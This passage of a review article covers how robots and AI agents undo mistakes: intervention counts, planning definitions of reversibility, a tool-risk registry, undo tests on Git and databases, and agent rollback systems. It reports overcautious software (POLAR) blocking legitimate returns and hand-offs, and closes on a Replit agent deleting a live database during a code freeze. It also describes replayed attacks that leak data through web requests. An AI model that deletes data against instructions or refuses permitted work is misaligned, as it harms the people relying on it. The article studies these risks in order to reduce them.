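The measure also gives every intervention the same weight. Eysenbach and colleagues named this as a weakness of their own method, since a broken wine glass is a worse failure than a block pushed out of reach. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) measured both interventions and human time on a home-built arm that moved a cube into a tray and back again. They compared a rule that called a person only when the cube was out of reach with one that also called after two failures in a row. The second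 rule needed about twice as many interventions per success (0.29 against 0.14) but more than four times as much human time (10.4 seconds against 2.3).

Most of the extra time, 7.1 of the 10.4 seconds, came from cubes knocked out of reach, which had little to do with the rule. A single 130-second repair accounts for about 6 of those 7.1 seconds. Unnecessary calls after repeated failures added only 0.8 seconds. With five sessions and eleven interventions in total, the experiment is too small to settle which rule is better, but it does show that one long repair can add a lot of time while adding only one intervention to the count.

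Telrandhe and Sharma propose instead that the robot ask for help only when the expected benefit is worth the person's time. A requested reset took 8.8 seconds of human time, and a success was worth about 50 seconds of robot time. If both kinds of time are equally valuable, a reset must raise the next attempt's chance of success by at least about 17 percentage points to be worthwhile. In the logs, an attempt right after a failure was as likely to succeed as any other, so under this rule the robot would never have called anyone after a failure. They have so far only applied the rule to recorded data.

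### A helper who always comes

In the PAINT model, the person arrives immediately, always succeeds and never tires of requests. Telrandhe and Sharma's robot arm takes 800 control steps in about 48 seconds. At that speed, PAINT's 3 million training steps would take about 50 hours, and a robot that asked for help once per 25,000 steps would ask every 25 minutes. If the person took 25 minutes to arrive, the robot would spend half its time waiting.

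The person who labels states as reversible or irreversible can also make mistakes. Xie and colleagues simulated a person who gave wrong labels 20% of the time in certain parts of the maze. To reduce the effect of these errors, they had the program ask about ten neighboring states and take the majority answer. The robot reached the goal in 80% of attempts when the errors marked safe places as irreversible, and in 60% when they marked trenches as reversible.

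Another reason for caution is that an intervention count partly measures the operator's habits. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots during training and took over the controls to correct them. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the case. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) found that the timing of interventions significantly affected how well training converged, and that leaving the robot to explore was often more effective than frequent guidance. The same operator did all the online training in that study, to keep it consistent. These results probably overstate the problem for simple resets, because steering an arm through a delicate task is much easier to get wrong than putting a block back on a table.

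### Fewer interventions on real robots

Leave No Trace and PAINT were tested in simulation, while much of the work from 2025 and 2026 uses real arms. The amount of human help has fallen considerably, although each research group counts something different.

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, count "intervention-requiring failures", such as breaking a fragile object or knocking something out of reach. Their system predicts a failure a few steps ahead and switches to a second policy that steers away from it. This cut such failures by 73.1% during training on a real robot arm. They call the second policy a recovery policy, but it acts before the failure, so the reduction comes from preventing failures rather than recovering from them.

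*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of training steps in which a person controls the robot arm. Its software detects when the robot has stopped making progress and guides it back to a promising state. Across five tasks, that share fell from 34.3% to 14.6%, and the success rate after training rose from 81% to 88%.

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in replacing the person. Coding agents write a program that resets the scene with the robot's own arm, and people check and correct it during setup. The agents then improve the robot's policy without human intervention. The policy in training can't change the reset program, so relative to the policy, the reset is a restore by surrounding software, which belongs in set 3. People do their work once, during setup, so a count of interventions during training would not include it.

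*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that a robot can need fewer manual resets and still depend on a prepared workspace, a backup controller or expert corrections. Help is easiest to automate for states that the arm could have left anyway with a better policy. A program that works through the arm can't pick up a cube from the floor if the arm can't reach it, so a person is still needed unless the robot learns not to knock the cube there.

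### Help in training and help in use

Most of these figures measure how much help a robot needed during training, not how often the trained robot will need rescuing. In PAINT, the reset action is part of the learning program, and the resulting policy contains only ordinary actions. Xie and colleagues score that policy from a starting state. A robot that needed 100 resets in training might never get stuck again, or it might get stuck on its first day in a kitchen with a narrower table, with nobody there to reset it.

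*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how often a robot needs human help, which is closer to what an owner would want to know. When the robot gets into trouble, software tries a learned recovery, such as pushing down a ring that has caught on its peg, and checks whether the robot can resume the task. If no recovery works, a person demonstrates one, and the robot trains on it before the next round. On one task, human intervention fell from 87.5% in the first round to 0% in the fourth. The robot was doing the real task while it collected this data, so the trend is some evidence about use as well as training, though only for that task.

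Across four real tasks, the trained task policy succeeded 77.5% of the time alone and 87.5% with recovery skills. Neither figure includes human rescues. They differ only in whether "the robot" includes the software that steps in when the task policy fails.

ENPIRE's agents reached a 99% success rate on several difficult tasks, but an attempt counted as a success if the robot managed it within eight retries. If the tries were independent, a robot that succeeded only about 40% of the time on each would score 99%. Xiao and colleagues point out that the tries aren't independent, since the robot sees its earlier failure. They include retries on purpose because they consider recovery part of the skill. Counting retries is fair for pins and cable ties, where a failed try usually leaves the robot able to try again, but the first-try rate would matter more for a robot carrying glasses, which can break.

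## Undo tests on files, Git and databases

PAINT judged a state by whether the robot could get back from it to where it had started. Planning researchers ask much the same about a single action, which is *reversible* if some later sequence of actions restores the state from before it. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2026), in *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, define this relative to a set S of states and a set A of actions. Write a[s] for the state that results from taking action a in state s. Then a is reversible if, for every state s in S where the agent can take it, some sequence π of actions from A gives

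π[a[s]] = s

Loading a package onto a truck is reversible in this sense, because the agent can unload it at the same place. If A didn't include "unload", loading would be irreversible, even with the same truck and package.

Reversible actions are useful in planning because they are safe in one respect. Med, Chrpa and colleagues (2024) point out in *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* that such an action can't lead to a dead end unless the agent was already in one. Once the agent has reversed the action, any plan that would have worked before it will still work.

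Their own example is airing a room by opening its door and window. Closing the window might break it, and the model has no action that repairs a broken window. Airing the room is therefore only *weakly* reversible: the agent can restore the room if all goes well. If the agent also had a way to close the window that never broke it but required a closed door, airing the room would be *strongly* reversible, because the agent could shut the door first and be sure to succeed eventually. A glazier could also fix a broken window, but the model doesn't include one.

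The definition also assumes that somebody knows the earlier state. Suppose a command sets a switch in a settings file to "off", whatever it was before. The command is reversible, since the agent can set the switch back to "on" or leave it at "off", but nobody can tell from the file which is right. Planners call an action *uniformly* reversible if the same sequence of actions undoes it for every earlier state, and this command is not uniformly reversible. A real system needs a saved copy to show what the earlier setting was.

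### An early undo check for cloud servers

*Supporting Undoability in System Operations* (Weber, Wada and colleagues, 2013) turns this definition into a tool for administrators of Amazon's cloud service. For each operation, the tool considers every possible starting state and result, and uses a planning program to search for a way back from the result to the starting state. If the planner fails to find one in even one case, the operation is not undoable.

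Many operations fail this test as they stand. Deleting a virtual disk destroys its contents, and stopping and restarting a virtual machine may change its network address. Weber and colleagues therefore removed unrecoverable failures from the model before testing it, along with a few properties that an administrator might not need back, such as creation times. They also added a "pseudo-delete", which delays deletion until a later "commit" command, and an "undelete" to cancel it. With these changes, the tool checked all 35 actions by solving 1,330 planning problems in 11 seconds, and the team confirmed that it could undo several of its own routine tasks.

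Ignoring creation times only loosens the definition of success, while the pseudo-delete lets administrators undo deletions they couldn't undo before, though only until the commit.

### Five classes for agent tools

Waghmare and Sufi apply the same idea to the tools that agents call today. They sort tool calls into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have with each. Their registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The last column of this table gives the number of those tools in each class.

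| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside changed | Act | 333 |
| R1, restorable | The agent puts the exact earlier state back | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 |
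| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation is possible | Never act autonomously | 115 |

About 62% of the tools have no effect to undo. Of the other 203, the registry puts 57% in R4 and 15% in R1.

To qualify for R1, a call has to meet all three conditions for exact restoration: a full record, an agent that can restore it alone, and no outside observers. An audit log may meet only the first. In the database migration, a snapshot that only an operator can restore meets the first condition but not the second, so dropping that table belongs in R3. If the agent may restore the snapshot itself, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change, it belongs in R1.

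The second condition explicitly rules out counting human help, at least for the two classes that call for the least supervision. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, human help can still keep a call out of R4. R3 includes errors that people can fix, but it also covers changes to access rights, credentials and availability, no matter who could reverse them. Waghmare and Sufi list this mixture among the scheme's limits.

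Some calls are labeled R4 out of caution. A call gets the class of its worst applicable effect, and a call that the software doesn't recognize goes into R4 by default. The scheme also assumes that each tool works as intended, so it doesn't cover errors caused by a faulty tool.

The Model Context Protocol has its own labels, such as "read-only" and "destructive", but they don't specify who may restore what. When Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their five classes, the result differed from the registry for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. No combination of the protocol's labels translates to R2, so all 13 R2 tools in the comparison received a different class.

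### How far to trust the labels

All the registry's labels are drafts, which Waghmare and Sufi wrote and checked with AI assistance. In the only completed review, 75 of 148 ratings matched the drafts, 67 were higher, meaning harder to undo, and six were lower. The differences came from the question of who can perform the recovery and from assumptions about outside observers and possible failures.

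The ratings changed most for the tools with a draft label of R1, whose effects an agent was supposed to be able to undo exactly. Only one of these 31 tools kept the label. Fifteen moved to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Waghmare and Sufi don't give a separate count for each reason, so it isn't clear how many of the ten moved to R3 because a person would have to do the repair.

This is weak evidence about the labels' accuracy. Sufi, the reviewer, approved 139 of the 148 ratings in batches after an AI system proposed them. At least one proposal wrongly put a browser search tool in R0, overlooking an option that writes the results to a file. No second reviewer has rated the same tools.

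The overall match rate of 51% may also understate the registry's accuracy, because the sample included every R1 and R2 tool but only 34 of the 333 R0 tools, and most of those 34 matched. Weighting each class by its actual size would raise the rate to about 74%. The higher rate wouldn't help an operator who wants to know which changes an agent can safely undo, because those labels changed most.

### Restoring a file after a colleague has edited it

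Waghmare and Sufi also tested some of the undo procedures directly. A test program saved the earlier state and carried out the recovery, so these experiments show whether recovery is possible but not whether an agent would work out how to do it.

The first experiment used four versions of a text file, with different characters and line endings. In each version, the program made an agent's edit and then tried to undo it in one of three ways. It could restore the whole snapshot, restore it only if nobody had changed the file since, or merge the changes so as to remove only the agent's edit. With four scenarios, this made 48 observations. In three of the scenarios the program had a saved copy, and all four versions of the file gave the same results:

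| After the agent's edit | Restore snapshot | Restore only if unchanged | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's edit | Leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| A colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's edit | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

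In the fourth scenario the program couldn't save a copy beforehand. The classifier then treated the edit as R4 and withheld it.

Restoring the snapshot always brought back the exact bytes the file held before the agent's edit. By the planners' definition this is a perfect reversal, since π[a[s]] = s. But the definition covers only the states before the edit and after the restore, not changes other people made in between. If the goal includes keeping the colleague's paragraph, restoring the snapshot is a second error, which may be harder to repair than the first if nobody has a copy of that paragraph.

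When the program leaves the file alone, somebody still has to decide what the line should say. In practice this will often be a person. The agent could have undone its own edit a minute earlier, but once a colleague has changed the same line, the repair may need human help. (The colleague's edits always came after the agent's and before the recovery, so the experiment doesn't cover people who save the file while the recovery is running.)

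### Git and a small database

The second set of experiments used six real tools for Git and SQLite, a small database engine built into many applications. It covered 16 scenarios with two sets of text each, for a total of 32 observations, and a complete repeat gave the same results.

The registry puts Git's commit tool in R1. Its documented undo is a "soft reset", which moves the branch back by one commit and leaves the files unchanged. After an ordinary commit, the reset restored everything the experiment measured.

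The soft reset worked less well after a merge. While a merge is waiting for its final commit, Git keeps marker files that identify the other branch's commit and hold the planned message. Committing the merge removes these markers. In both tests, the reset restored the branch, the files and the list of changes ready to commit, but not the markers. The project looks the same as before, but Git no longer treats it as in the middle of a merge, so an agent that commits again will make an ordinary commit with no link to the other branch. Another procedure might restore the markers too, so the merge isn't necessarily irreversible. The R1 label just needs the condition that no merge was pending.

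The soft reset can also undo the wrong person's work, because it removes the latest commit no matter who made it. When a contributor had committed after the agent, the reset took the contributor's commit off the branch and left the agent's mistake in place. The contributor's file was still on disk, so the reset's error was fixable. A check that refused to reset a branch with newer commits protected the contributor's work but also left the agent's commit in place.

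The SQLite results were similar. Dropping a table that the agent had just created normally returned the database to its earlier state, but if the table numbered its rows automatically, an empty internal table stayed behind. That leftover table is harmless for most purposes, but it is why the registry puts table creation in R2 instead of R1. If somebody had added a row to the new table in the meantime, dropping the table destroyed that row, and the database again looked exactly as it had before the agent acted.

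The registry puts the tool for changing existing rows in R4. Its updates take effect before it returns, so the database's rollback command can't undo them. But when the test program had saved the old values in advance, it could write them back. It did so only if the row still held the agent's value, to avoid overwriting a newer change. The same tool's updates can therefore be irreversible on one system and easy to undo on another, depending on whether the old values were saved first.

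A third experiment tested what happens to an unsaved draft when an agent closes a browser tab. It covered 46 cases each in Chromium and Firefox and 20 in Safari, and ran every case twice. Reopening the tab restored text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. It did not restore a draft in a rich-text editor in any of the three. All three browsers recovered the full draft if the page saved every keystroke to the browser's local storage. Waghmare and Sufi controlled Safari differently from the other two, so the browser may not explain the whole difference. Still, the registry labels every tab closure R3, and no single label fits all these cases.

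### What a backup can't undo

The third condition for exact restoration concerns outsiders, and none of these experiments involved any. Restoring the mailbox from a backup doesn't undo the email of customer records, because the stranger has already read it. Operators may lower the class of other calls if they can justify it, but an intentional disclosure stays in R4.

The boundary is less clear for notifications, which many tools send automatically when something changes. Waghmare and Sufi ignore these incidental messages and classify the call by the change itself. They acknowledge that their guidance on this is not clear enough, and a reviewer who counts every message as a disclosure will give higher ratings.

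Other classifications are more lenient. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which proposes software for agents that operate graphical interfaces, treats a mistaken notification as compensable because the agent can send a cancellation afterwards. That is reasonable for a meeting invitation with the wrong date, but not for a list of patients. The two schemes differ on whether correcting what the recipient believes is enough, or the recipient must never have seen the message. The paper also requires the rollback screen to mark any effects that the system can't compensate for automatically, so that users don't mistake a partial undo for a complete one.

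Disclosure is also hard to spot in advance. Fetching a web page looks like reading, but the requested address can carry private data to whoever runs the site. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that moves such requests to R4 once the agent has read any data, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed 29 recorded attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. A simpler rule that required approval before every write would have stopped 18 of them, and the new rule would have stopped all 29. Stopping the other 11 depended on treating a web request as a possible leak.

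### What it costs to undo an order

*Revisable by Design* also counts an action as irreversible if compensating for it would be prohibitively expensive, but it gives no figure, so the boundary is a matter of opinion. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, supply one by giving each action a cost and checking whether the agent can undo a step within a budget k. A *weak* budget is enough if every uncertain step of the recovery goes well, while a *strong* budget is enough however those steps turn out.

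Their example is an agent that shops for a user. It can search for an item, add it to the cart, remove it, place an order, cancel an order that hasn't shipped, or return an item that has. Returning an item costs 10 and every other action costs 1. If an item sells out before the agent adds it to the cart, the agent has to search again.

Undoing "add to cart" always takes one action. The agent removes the item if it is in the cart, or searches again if it has sold out. Either action returns the agent to the earlier state, with an item selected but not in the cart.

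Undoing an order means getting back to the point where the item was in the cart. Before shipping, the agent cancels, searches and adds the item again, for a total of 3. After shipping, the cost is

10 + 1 + 1 = 12

and this is the weak budget. But the last step may fail, and each failure adds another search and another attempt. After n failures the total is 12 + 2n, which has no upper limit, so no strong budget exists.

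The missing upper limit is less alarming than it sounds. The model contains no probabilities, but if adding an item failed one time in ten, the agent would need 1/0.9 attempts on average, at a cost of 2 each. The average cost of undoing a shipped order would then be 10 + 2/0.9, or about 12.2. The limit is missing partly because the undo must restore the exact earlier state, and a user who didn't want the item probably doesn't want it back in the cart. If it is enough for the item to be gone and the money refunded, the agent only has to return the item, and the cost in this model is never more than 10.

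Canonaco and colleagues ran their method on 1,871 actions from standard planning problems. They found a guaranteed upper limit on the cost of undoing 383 of them. For another 506, recovery was certain eventually, but they found no limit on its cost. Of these 506, 504 came from a single problem domain. They proved that 158 actions were irreversible, and their tests couldn't classify 813.

### Approval before, repair after

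This account involves people only before the action. If an action has no acceptable strong budget, the agent should ask a human for approval. For example, the agent can add items to the cart freely but may need permission to place an order.

Asking the user for approval makes a mistaken order less likely, but an order approved by mistake is no easier or cheaper to return. Asking also interrupts harmless work. In the replay by Waghmare and Sufi, the rule with the web-request check would have triggered 1,904 approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs. Of the 770 harmless runs that had succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request. All the runs used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, and the benchmark tasks may need approval more or less often than real work does.

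The shopping model treats a return as something the agent does by itself, at a fixed cost and with certain success. In reality the agent can only request a return, because somebody has to pack and send the item and the seller has to accept it. If the shop's software refunds every return within 30 days, the return is close to an undo the agent can call, except that somebody still has to send the parcel. If an employee inspects the item and decides whether to refund it, the refund is outside help, like the restore by the database operator.

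The result changes if the seller can refuse a return and a refusal is final. The weak budget is still 12, because it considers only the case in which everything goes well. But the agent can no longer be certain of undoing a shipped order, however large its budget or however long it waits. The order therefore moves from strongly reversible with an unlimited budget to weakly reversible, solely because the seller now decides whether to accept the return. The agent's list of actions should therefore include "Return item" only as a request, with the seller's answer as an uncertain outcome.

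*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) treats returns in nearly the opposite way. Its software looks for a sequence of actions that would reverse each tool call, and refuses the call if it can't find a good enough one. It refuses to return a delivered order because it classifies the return as an irreversible effect on the outside world. It classifies handing a customer over to a human the same way.

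An agent can repair a mistaken order by returning the goods or by handing over to a person who can fix it. Blocking both actions because they are irreversible can leave the mistake with no remedy, although a refund may also be hard to reverse. In a simulated shop, POLAR blocked 150 return requests by the model GPT-OSS-120B, whose average task score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Kang and colleagues think that refusing legitimate requests is a plausible reason for the fall, though they had no independent labels to show which blocked calls were harmful.

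## Agents that can roll back their own work

Waghmare and Sufi's undo experiments left open whether an agent would know when or how far to go back. Several systems from 2026 build rollback into the software that runs the agent. Depending on the system, either the agent or the software decides when to use it.

### How AgentRewind works

An agent that notices a mistake can normally only add more actions to the ones it has already taken. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, describe a system that also lets it go back. Each time the agent calls its language model, the system records a checkpoint

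d = (c, s)

where c is the agent's context (the instructions, messages and tool results that the model can see) and s is the contents of its working directory. The software stores the files as commits in a separate Git repository outside that directory, so they don't get mixed up with any repository the agent is working on.

The agent has two extra tools. One lists up to 80 earlier checkpoints, with a summary of what happened after each. The other takes the agent back to a checkpoint of its choice and requires it to write a note on what it has learned, such as which ideas turned out to be wrong. The software then stops the current run, restores the files, and starts a new run with only the context up to the checkpoint and the notes from every rewind so far. For steps before the checkpoint, the software copies the recorded results from a log instead of running the commands again, so an email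 sent in one of those steps doesn't go out twice.

This is an agent-callable undo, which belongs in set 2. The agent chooses whether to rewind and where to, but it doesn't have to detect its own errors. An automatic checker rejects the work and prompts the agent to choose between repairing it and going back. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that their system relies on outside validation to tell when the agent is stuck.

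### Results on MettleBench

The same team built MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks with 5 to 12 requirements each. A program checks the requirements in a fixed order and describes only the first requirement the agent's work fails to meet. A run ends when the work meets all of them, or when five submissions in a row fail at the same requirement.

In one of the tasks, an agent can reach a dead end through ordinary work. It has to remove leaked passwords from a Git repository's history and recover colleagues' commits that no longer belong to any branch. Removing the passwords for good involves deleting every commit that no branch uses. If the agent does this before recovering the colleagues' commits, it destroys them. No ordinary action can then bring them back, but a rewind can because AgentRewind keeps a copy of the repository.

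Zhuang and colleagues used two OpenAI models to compare four ways of continuing after a rejected submission. The table shows the share of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

| After a rejection | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Continue, with a monitor that blocks unsafe actions | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Software restarts the task and lists earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
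| Agent may rewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

The automatic restart belongs in set 3 because the software starts it without a request from the agent. Rewinding outperformed the restart with both models, though the difference in completed tasks was not statistically significant for GPT-5.4 mini (p = 0.10).

A task about astronomical image files shows why rewinding can do better than restarting. The agent had to repair a software library and then catalog some test files, six of which were deliberately malformed and had to stay unchanged. With GPT-5.4 mini, the agent repaired the library but ran the catalog program in the wrong mode, which overwrote the six files with valid images. An agent that could only continue made new malformed files, but their contents didn't match the originals. The automatic restart brought back the originals but discarded the library repairs, and all 26 restarts failed. The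 agent with AgentRewind returned to the moment before it ran the catalog program, kept its repairs, and finished the task.

### The same agent without the tool

Running the same model on the same tasks with and without the rollback tool can separate the agent's ability from the software's. The first and last rows of the table come close to this comparison. The tool eliminated about two thirds of GPT-5.4's failures but only about a quarter of GPT-5.4 mini's. Both models used the same software, so the benefit seems to depend on the model as well, although the smaller model's failures may also have been harder to fix by any method.

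In a stricter comparison, Zhuang and colleagues took 50 runs that had already failed and made two copies of each, with identical files and context. They told the agent in both copies to work out what had gone wrong, but gave only one of them the rewind tools and a sentence saying that it could go back. The agents with the tools recovered 15 of the 50 runs, and those without them recovered 4.

In the 35 runs that still failed, the agents were stuck only in the single-policy sense. Every MettleBench task has a known solution that uses no rollback, so an agent's state is not a dead end as long as it can rewind to the start. A better agent could go back and follow that solution.

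Removing parts of the tool shows what the agent contributes. All these figures are for GPT-5.4, which completed 62.2% of tasks with no rewinding:

- Restoring the files but leaving the failed attempt in the context gave 65.9%.
- Restoring the context but not the files gave 43.9%, probably because the old context no longer matched the files.
- Restoring both, but without the agent's notes, gave 51.2%.

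So a complete rollback without notes was worse than no rollback. This is probably because the model then gets the same input as before, and the experimenters had set it to choose its most probable output, so it tends to repeat its mistake. The software restores the state, but the rollback helps only if the agent writes a useful note.

### A rollback that the agent has to request

In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, the agent can call a tool to request a rollback and must give a reason, but a reviewer decides whether to roll back. If so, a selector chooses which checkpoint to restore. The reviewer also inspects the run every four to eight steps. The reviewer and selector are the same language model as the agent, with different instructions.

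The rollback counts as the agent's ability, and belongs in set 2, if the reviewer is part of the agent. Otherwise it belongs in set 3. The same model acts as both agent and reviewer, but the agent can't overrule the reviewer, which in one example refused the agent's first request and granted a later one. The arrangement resembles the protected GitHub branch where a revert needs approval, except that no person is involved.

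The experiments included 271 text-based science tasks from the ScienceWorld benchmark. The model DeepSeek-V3 completed 67.9% of them with no recovery system. It completed 73.4% when only the agent could trigger a review, 74.5% when reviews followed a fixed schedule, and 76.8% with the full system, which uses both and adjusts the schedule as it goes. Scheduled reviews led to only about three more completed tasks than agent-triggered ones, so on this evidence it makes little difference which method is used to start a review.

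The choice of checkpoint can matter more. With another model, Qwen3.8-27B, the system completed 75.6% of the tasks when it kept the reviewer and the memory but never rolled back. Always rolling back to the start reduced this to 71.6%, while the full selector raised it to 79.7%.

The comparison with no recovery system removes the rollback tool cleanly, because the agent's instructions don't mention rollback either. But it also removes about ten extra model calls per task. DeepSeek-V3 gained 8.9 percentage points with the full system and 2.6 when the system could review and reflect but not restore an earlier state, so only 6.3 points of the gain depended on rollback.

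Escaping dead ends may not account for all of those 6.3 points. In one example, the agent had to read an old spreadsheet and tried one missing conversion program after another. The reviewer rolled the agent back without being asked, and the agent then found a simpler method. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* acknowledges that the failed commands had damaged nothing, so the agent might have succeeded without a rollback. The rollback helped by leaving fewer failed attempts in the agent's context.

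In another example, a correct restore didn't help. An agent in a simulated house had to put a clean cloth on a countertop, but it had picked up a hand towel and could hold only one thing. Each time it tried to take the cloth, the simulator returned "Nothing happens." The reviewer concluded that the cloth couldn't be picked up, and this conclusion went into the memory that survives a rollback. The fourth rollback emptied the agent's hand, but the agent picked up the towel again, and after nine rollbacks it ran out of steps. It was never in a dead end, since it could have put the towel down at any time.

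### Software that refuses to roll back

*DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves decisions about rolling back entirely to the software that runs the agent. In the paper's example, a scheduling assistant proposes meeting times and then sends invitations for one of them. Suppose the software later detects that the first step used an out-of-date calendar. It could roll back and retry only that step, but the invitations would still be out, possibly for a time the new attempt doesn't propose.

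DART blocks such a rollback. For each step p, it keeps a list W(p) of what the step produced, and for each later step q a list R(q) of what that step may have used. It refuses to roll back p by itself if q has been committed, meaning that its result stands, and

W(p) ∩ R(q) ≠ ∅

that is, if the two lists have anything in common. It also refuses if the rollback would cross an effect that its rules treat as irreversible. In either case it reruns the whole task instead. Yang and colleagues prove that some such check is necessary. If the software rolls back p but leaves q as it is, q rests on a result that no longer exists, so nothing guarantees that the final outcome is valid.

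In tests with 47 recovery decisions, DART allowed 35 rollbacks and blocked 12, five because of later work and seven because of irreversible effects. Yang and colleagues found no unsafe rollbacks and no needless refusals. However, people had reviewed the rules for each type of task beforehand, the experimenters caused the failures at points the software could observe, and the team audited the decisions against its own specifications. Even if the 35 rollbacks were a random sample, the true rate of unsafe rollbacks could be as high as about 8%.

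The ability to roll back belongs to the software, since the model neither starts the rollback nor picks the restore point. In a key scheduling test with models from five different families, DART needed to repeat just one action. Rerunning the whole task repeated 26 actions and also succeeded every time, so DART saved work in that test but didn't complete a task that would otherwise have failed.

The three systems, and the automatic restart from the MettleBench comparison, divide the work as follows:

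| System | Who can start a rollback | Who picks the restore point | Helper set |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRewind | Agent | Agent | 2 |
| *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* | Reviewer, on the agent's request or on schedule | Selector | 2 or 3 |
| DART | Software, after a failure | Software | 3 |
| Automatic restart | Software, after a rejection | Always the start | 3 |

### The part of the state that stays changed

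Rerunning a task is safe only if the rerun starts from a clean state. If the scheduling assistant's invitations have gone to real people, a rerun may send them a second set. Zhang and Liu warn that retrying a tool call can duplicate an operation that has already taken effect, and that it may then be right to stop, even when a good checkpoint exists.

To describe this exactly, split the state into two parts, s = (x, y). A rollback restores x and leaves y alone. In AgentRewind, x is the context and most files in the working directory, while y includes sent emails, payments, databases on other machines and programs that are still running. Rolling back to a saved x₀ changes the state like this:

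(x, y) → (x₀, y)

Now suppose that y has one of a set B of bad values. No goal state has a y in B, and none of the agent's ordinary actions can take y out of B. Then y alone rules out the goal:

1. Every ordinary action leaves y in B, by assumption.
2. A rollback leaves y in B, because it doesn't change y.
3. No sequence of actions and rollbacks can therefore reach the goal, so P*(x, y) = 0 for every x.

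In the customer-record migration, the confidential email that a stranger has read belongs to y, the part that AgentRewind can't restore. A dropped table could belong to either part. AgentRewind can normally restore the table if the database is a file in the working directory, but not if the database runs on a company server.

Partial restoration also changes the arithmetic of free retries. Suppose an agent has only one way to attempt a job. Each attempt succeeds with probability p, does permanent damage that rules out the goal with probability q, and otherwise fails in a way that a free rollback can repair. The probability P of eventual success satisfies

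P = p + (1 − p − q) · P, so P = p/(p + q)

Suppose each attempt by an agent has a 50% chance of success and a 5% chance of causing permanent damage, and the agent rolls back and retries after any other failure. It will eventually succeed about 91% of the time, compared with 50% if it couldn't roll back and 100% if every failure were repairable. If the chance of success per attempt drops to 10% and the risk of permanent damage stays the same, the agent will eventually succeed only about 67% of the time, because it makes more attempts and each one risks permanent damage.

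Restoring x can even make things worse when y stays changed. For example, an agent pays a supplier, saves the receipt, and later rewinds to before the payment. The rewind deletes the receipt and the record of paying but doesn't reverse the payment, so the agent may pay again. A note could prevent this if the agent remembers to mention the payment. The instructions for writing the memory in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* are to treat earlier achievements as history, never as a description of the present. That is right for a restored file but wrong for the payment, which is still in force.

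*Revisable by Design* divides the state differently, into what the agent knows and what it has changed in the world. The software can always restore the agent's knowledge by cutting off the end of its context. Whether it can restore the world depends on which actions the agent took. The theory calls actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, "idempotent", and sorts the rest into reversible, compensable and irreversible. An irreversible action that conflicts with the goal leaves y stuck in B, but a compensable action doesn't, because a correction or cancellation can make it acceptable again. The theory's main result is that no algorithm can fully satisfy the user's request after an irreversible action that conflicts with it. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it means that a tool with a cancel function might help where a better model won't.

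Researchers have built few ways to undo an agent's actions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, but only 27 had any form of rollback, the rarest capability counted. The 27 include systems that only correct the agent's stored facts or compensate for a half-finished task. Undoing an external effect, such as a payment, is rarer still. The survey covers research, so it doesn't show how many commercial services offer a refund or cancel function that an agent could call.

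### Whether the gains carry over to live systems

One objection to all these results is that test environments are unusually easy to restore. In ScienceWorld and the simulated house, *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* goes back by resetting the simulator and replaying the earlier actions, which nobody can do with a company's customers. The emails, bookings and payments in the *Revisable by Design* experiments are also simulated. In the formula, q is close to 0 for these tests.

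The objection is weaker for coding agents. Much of their work consists of changing files in a separate directory, and software can save and restore those files just as well outside a benchmark. But AgentRewind doesn't restore files that contain passwords or other secrets. It also doesn't restore a Git history kept at the top level of the working directory, which affected two of the 82 tasks.

MettleBench's design may also favor rollback. It includes a task only if doing the steps in the wrong order makes it fail, and many of its tasks involve operations that ordinary tools can't undo. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, rewinding raised GPT-5.4's success rate only from 78.7% to 83.1%, and the automatic restart lowered it to 70.8%. Both benchmarks also provide a checker that reliably rejects bad work, whereas a live agent may not learn of its mistake until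 a customer complains.

A more convincing test would include actions with lasting outside effects, and would report success separately for runs in which the agent caused such an effect. Even MettleBench had some trouble of this kind when, four times, a command stopped to wait for keyboard input that never came. Restoring files doesn't end a running program, and the experiments set no time limit on commands, so Zhuang and colleagues had to stop the programs by hand. They discarded and repeated the affected runs.

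## Live data deleted by agents, and who restored it

AgentRewind and the other rollback systems save copies before anything goes wrong, and either the agent or its software can find them. On live systems, people sometimes learn only after a deletion what they can restore. News outlets reported four such cases between July 2025 and October 2026, though the broadcaster in the last case denies that an AI deleted anything.

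### A rollback that the agent called impossible

Replit runs an online service where people build apps by telling an AI agent what they want. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin had been building an app there for nine days when the agent deleted the app's live database of business contacts during a "code freeze", which was supposed to stop all changes.

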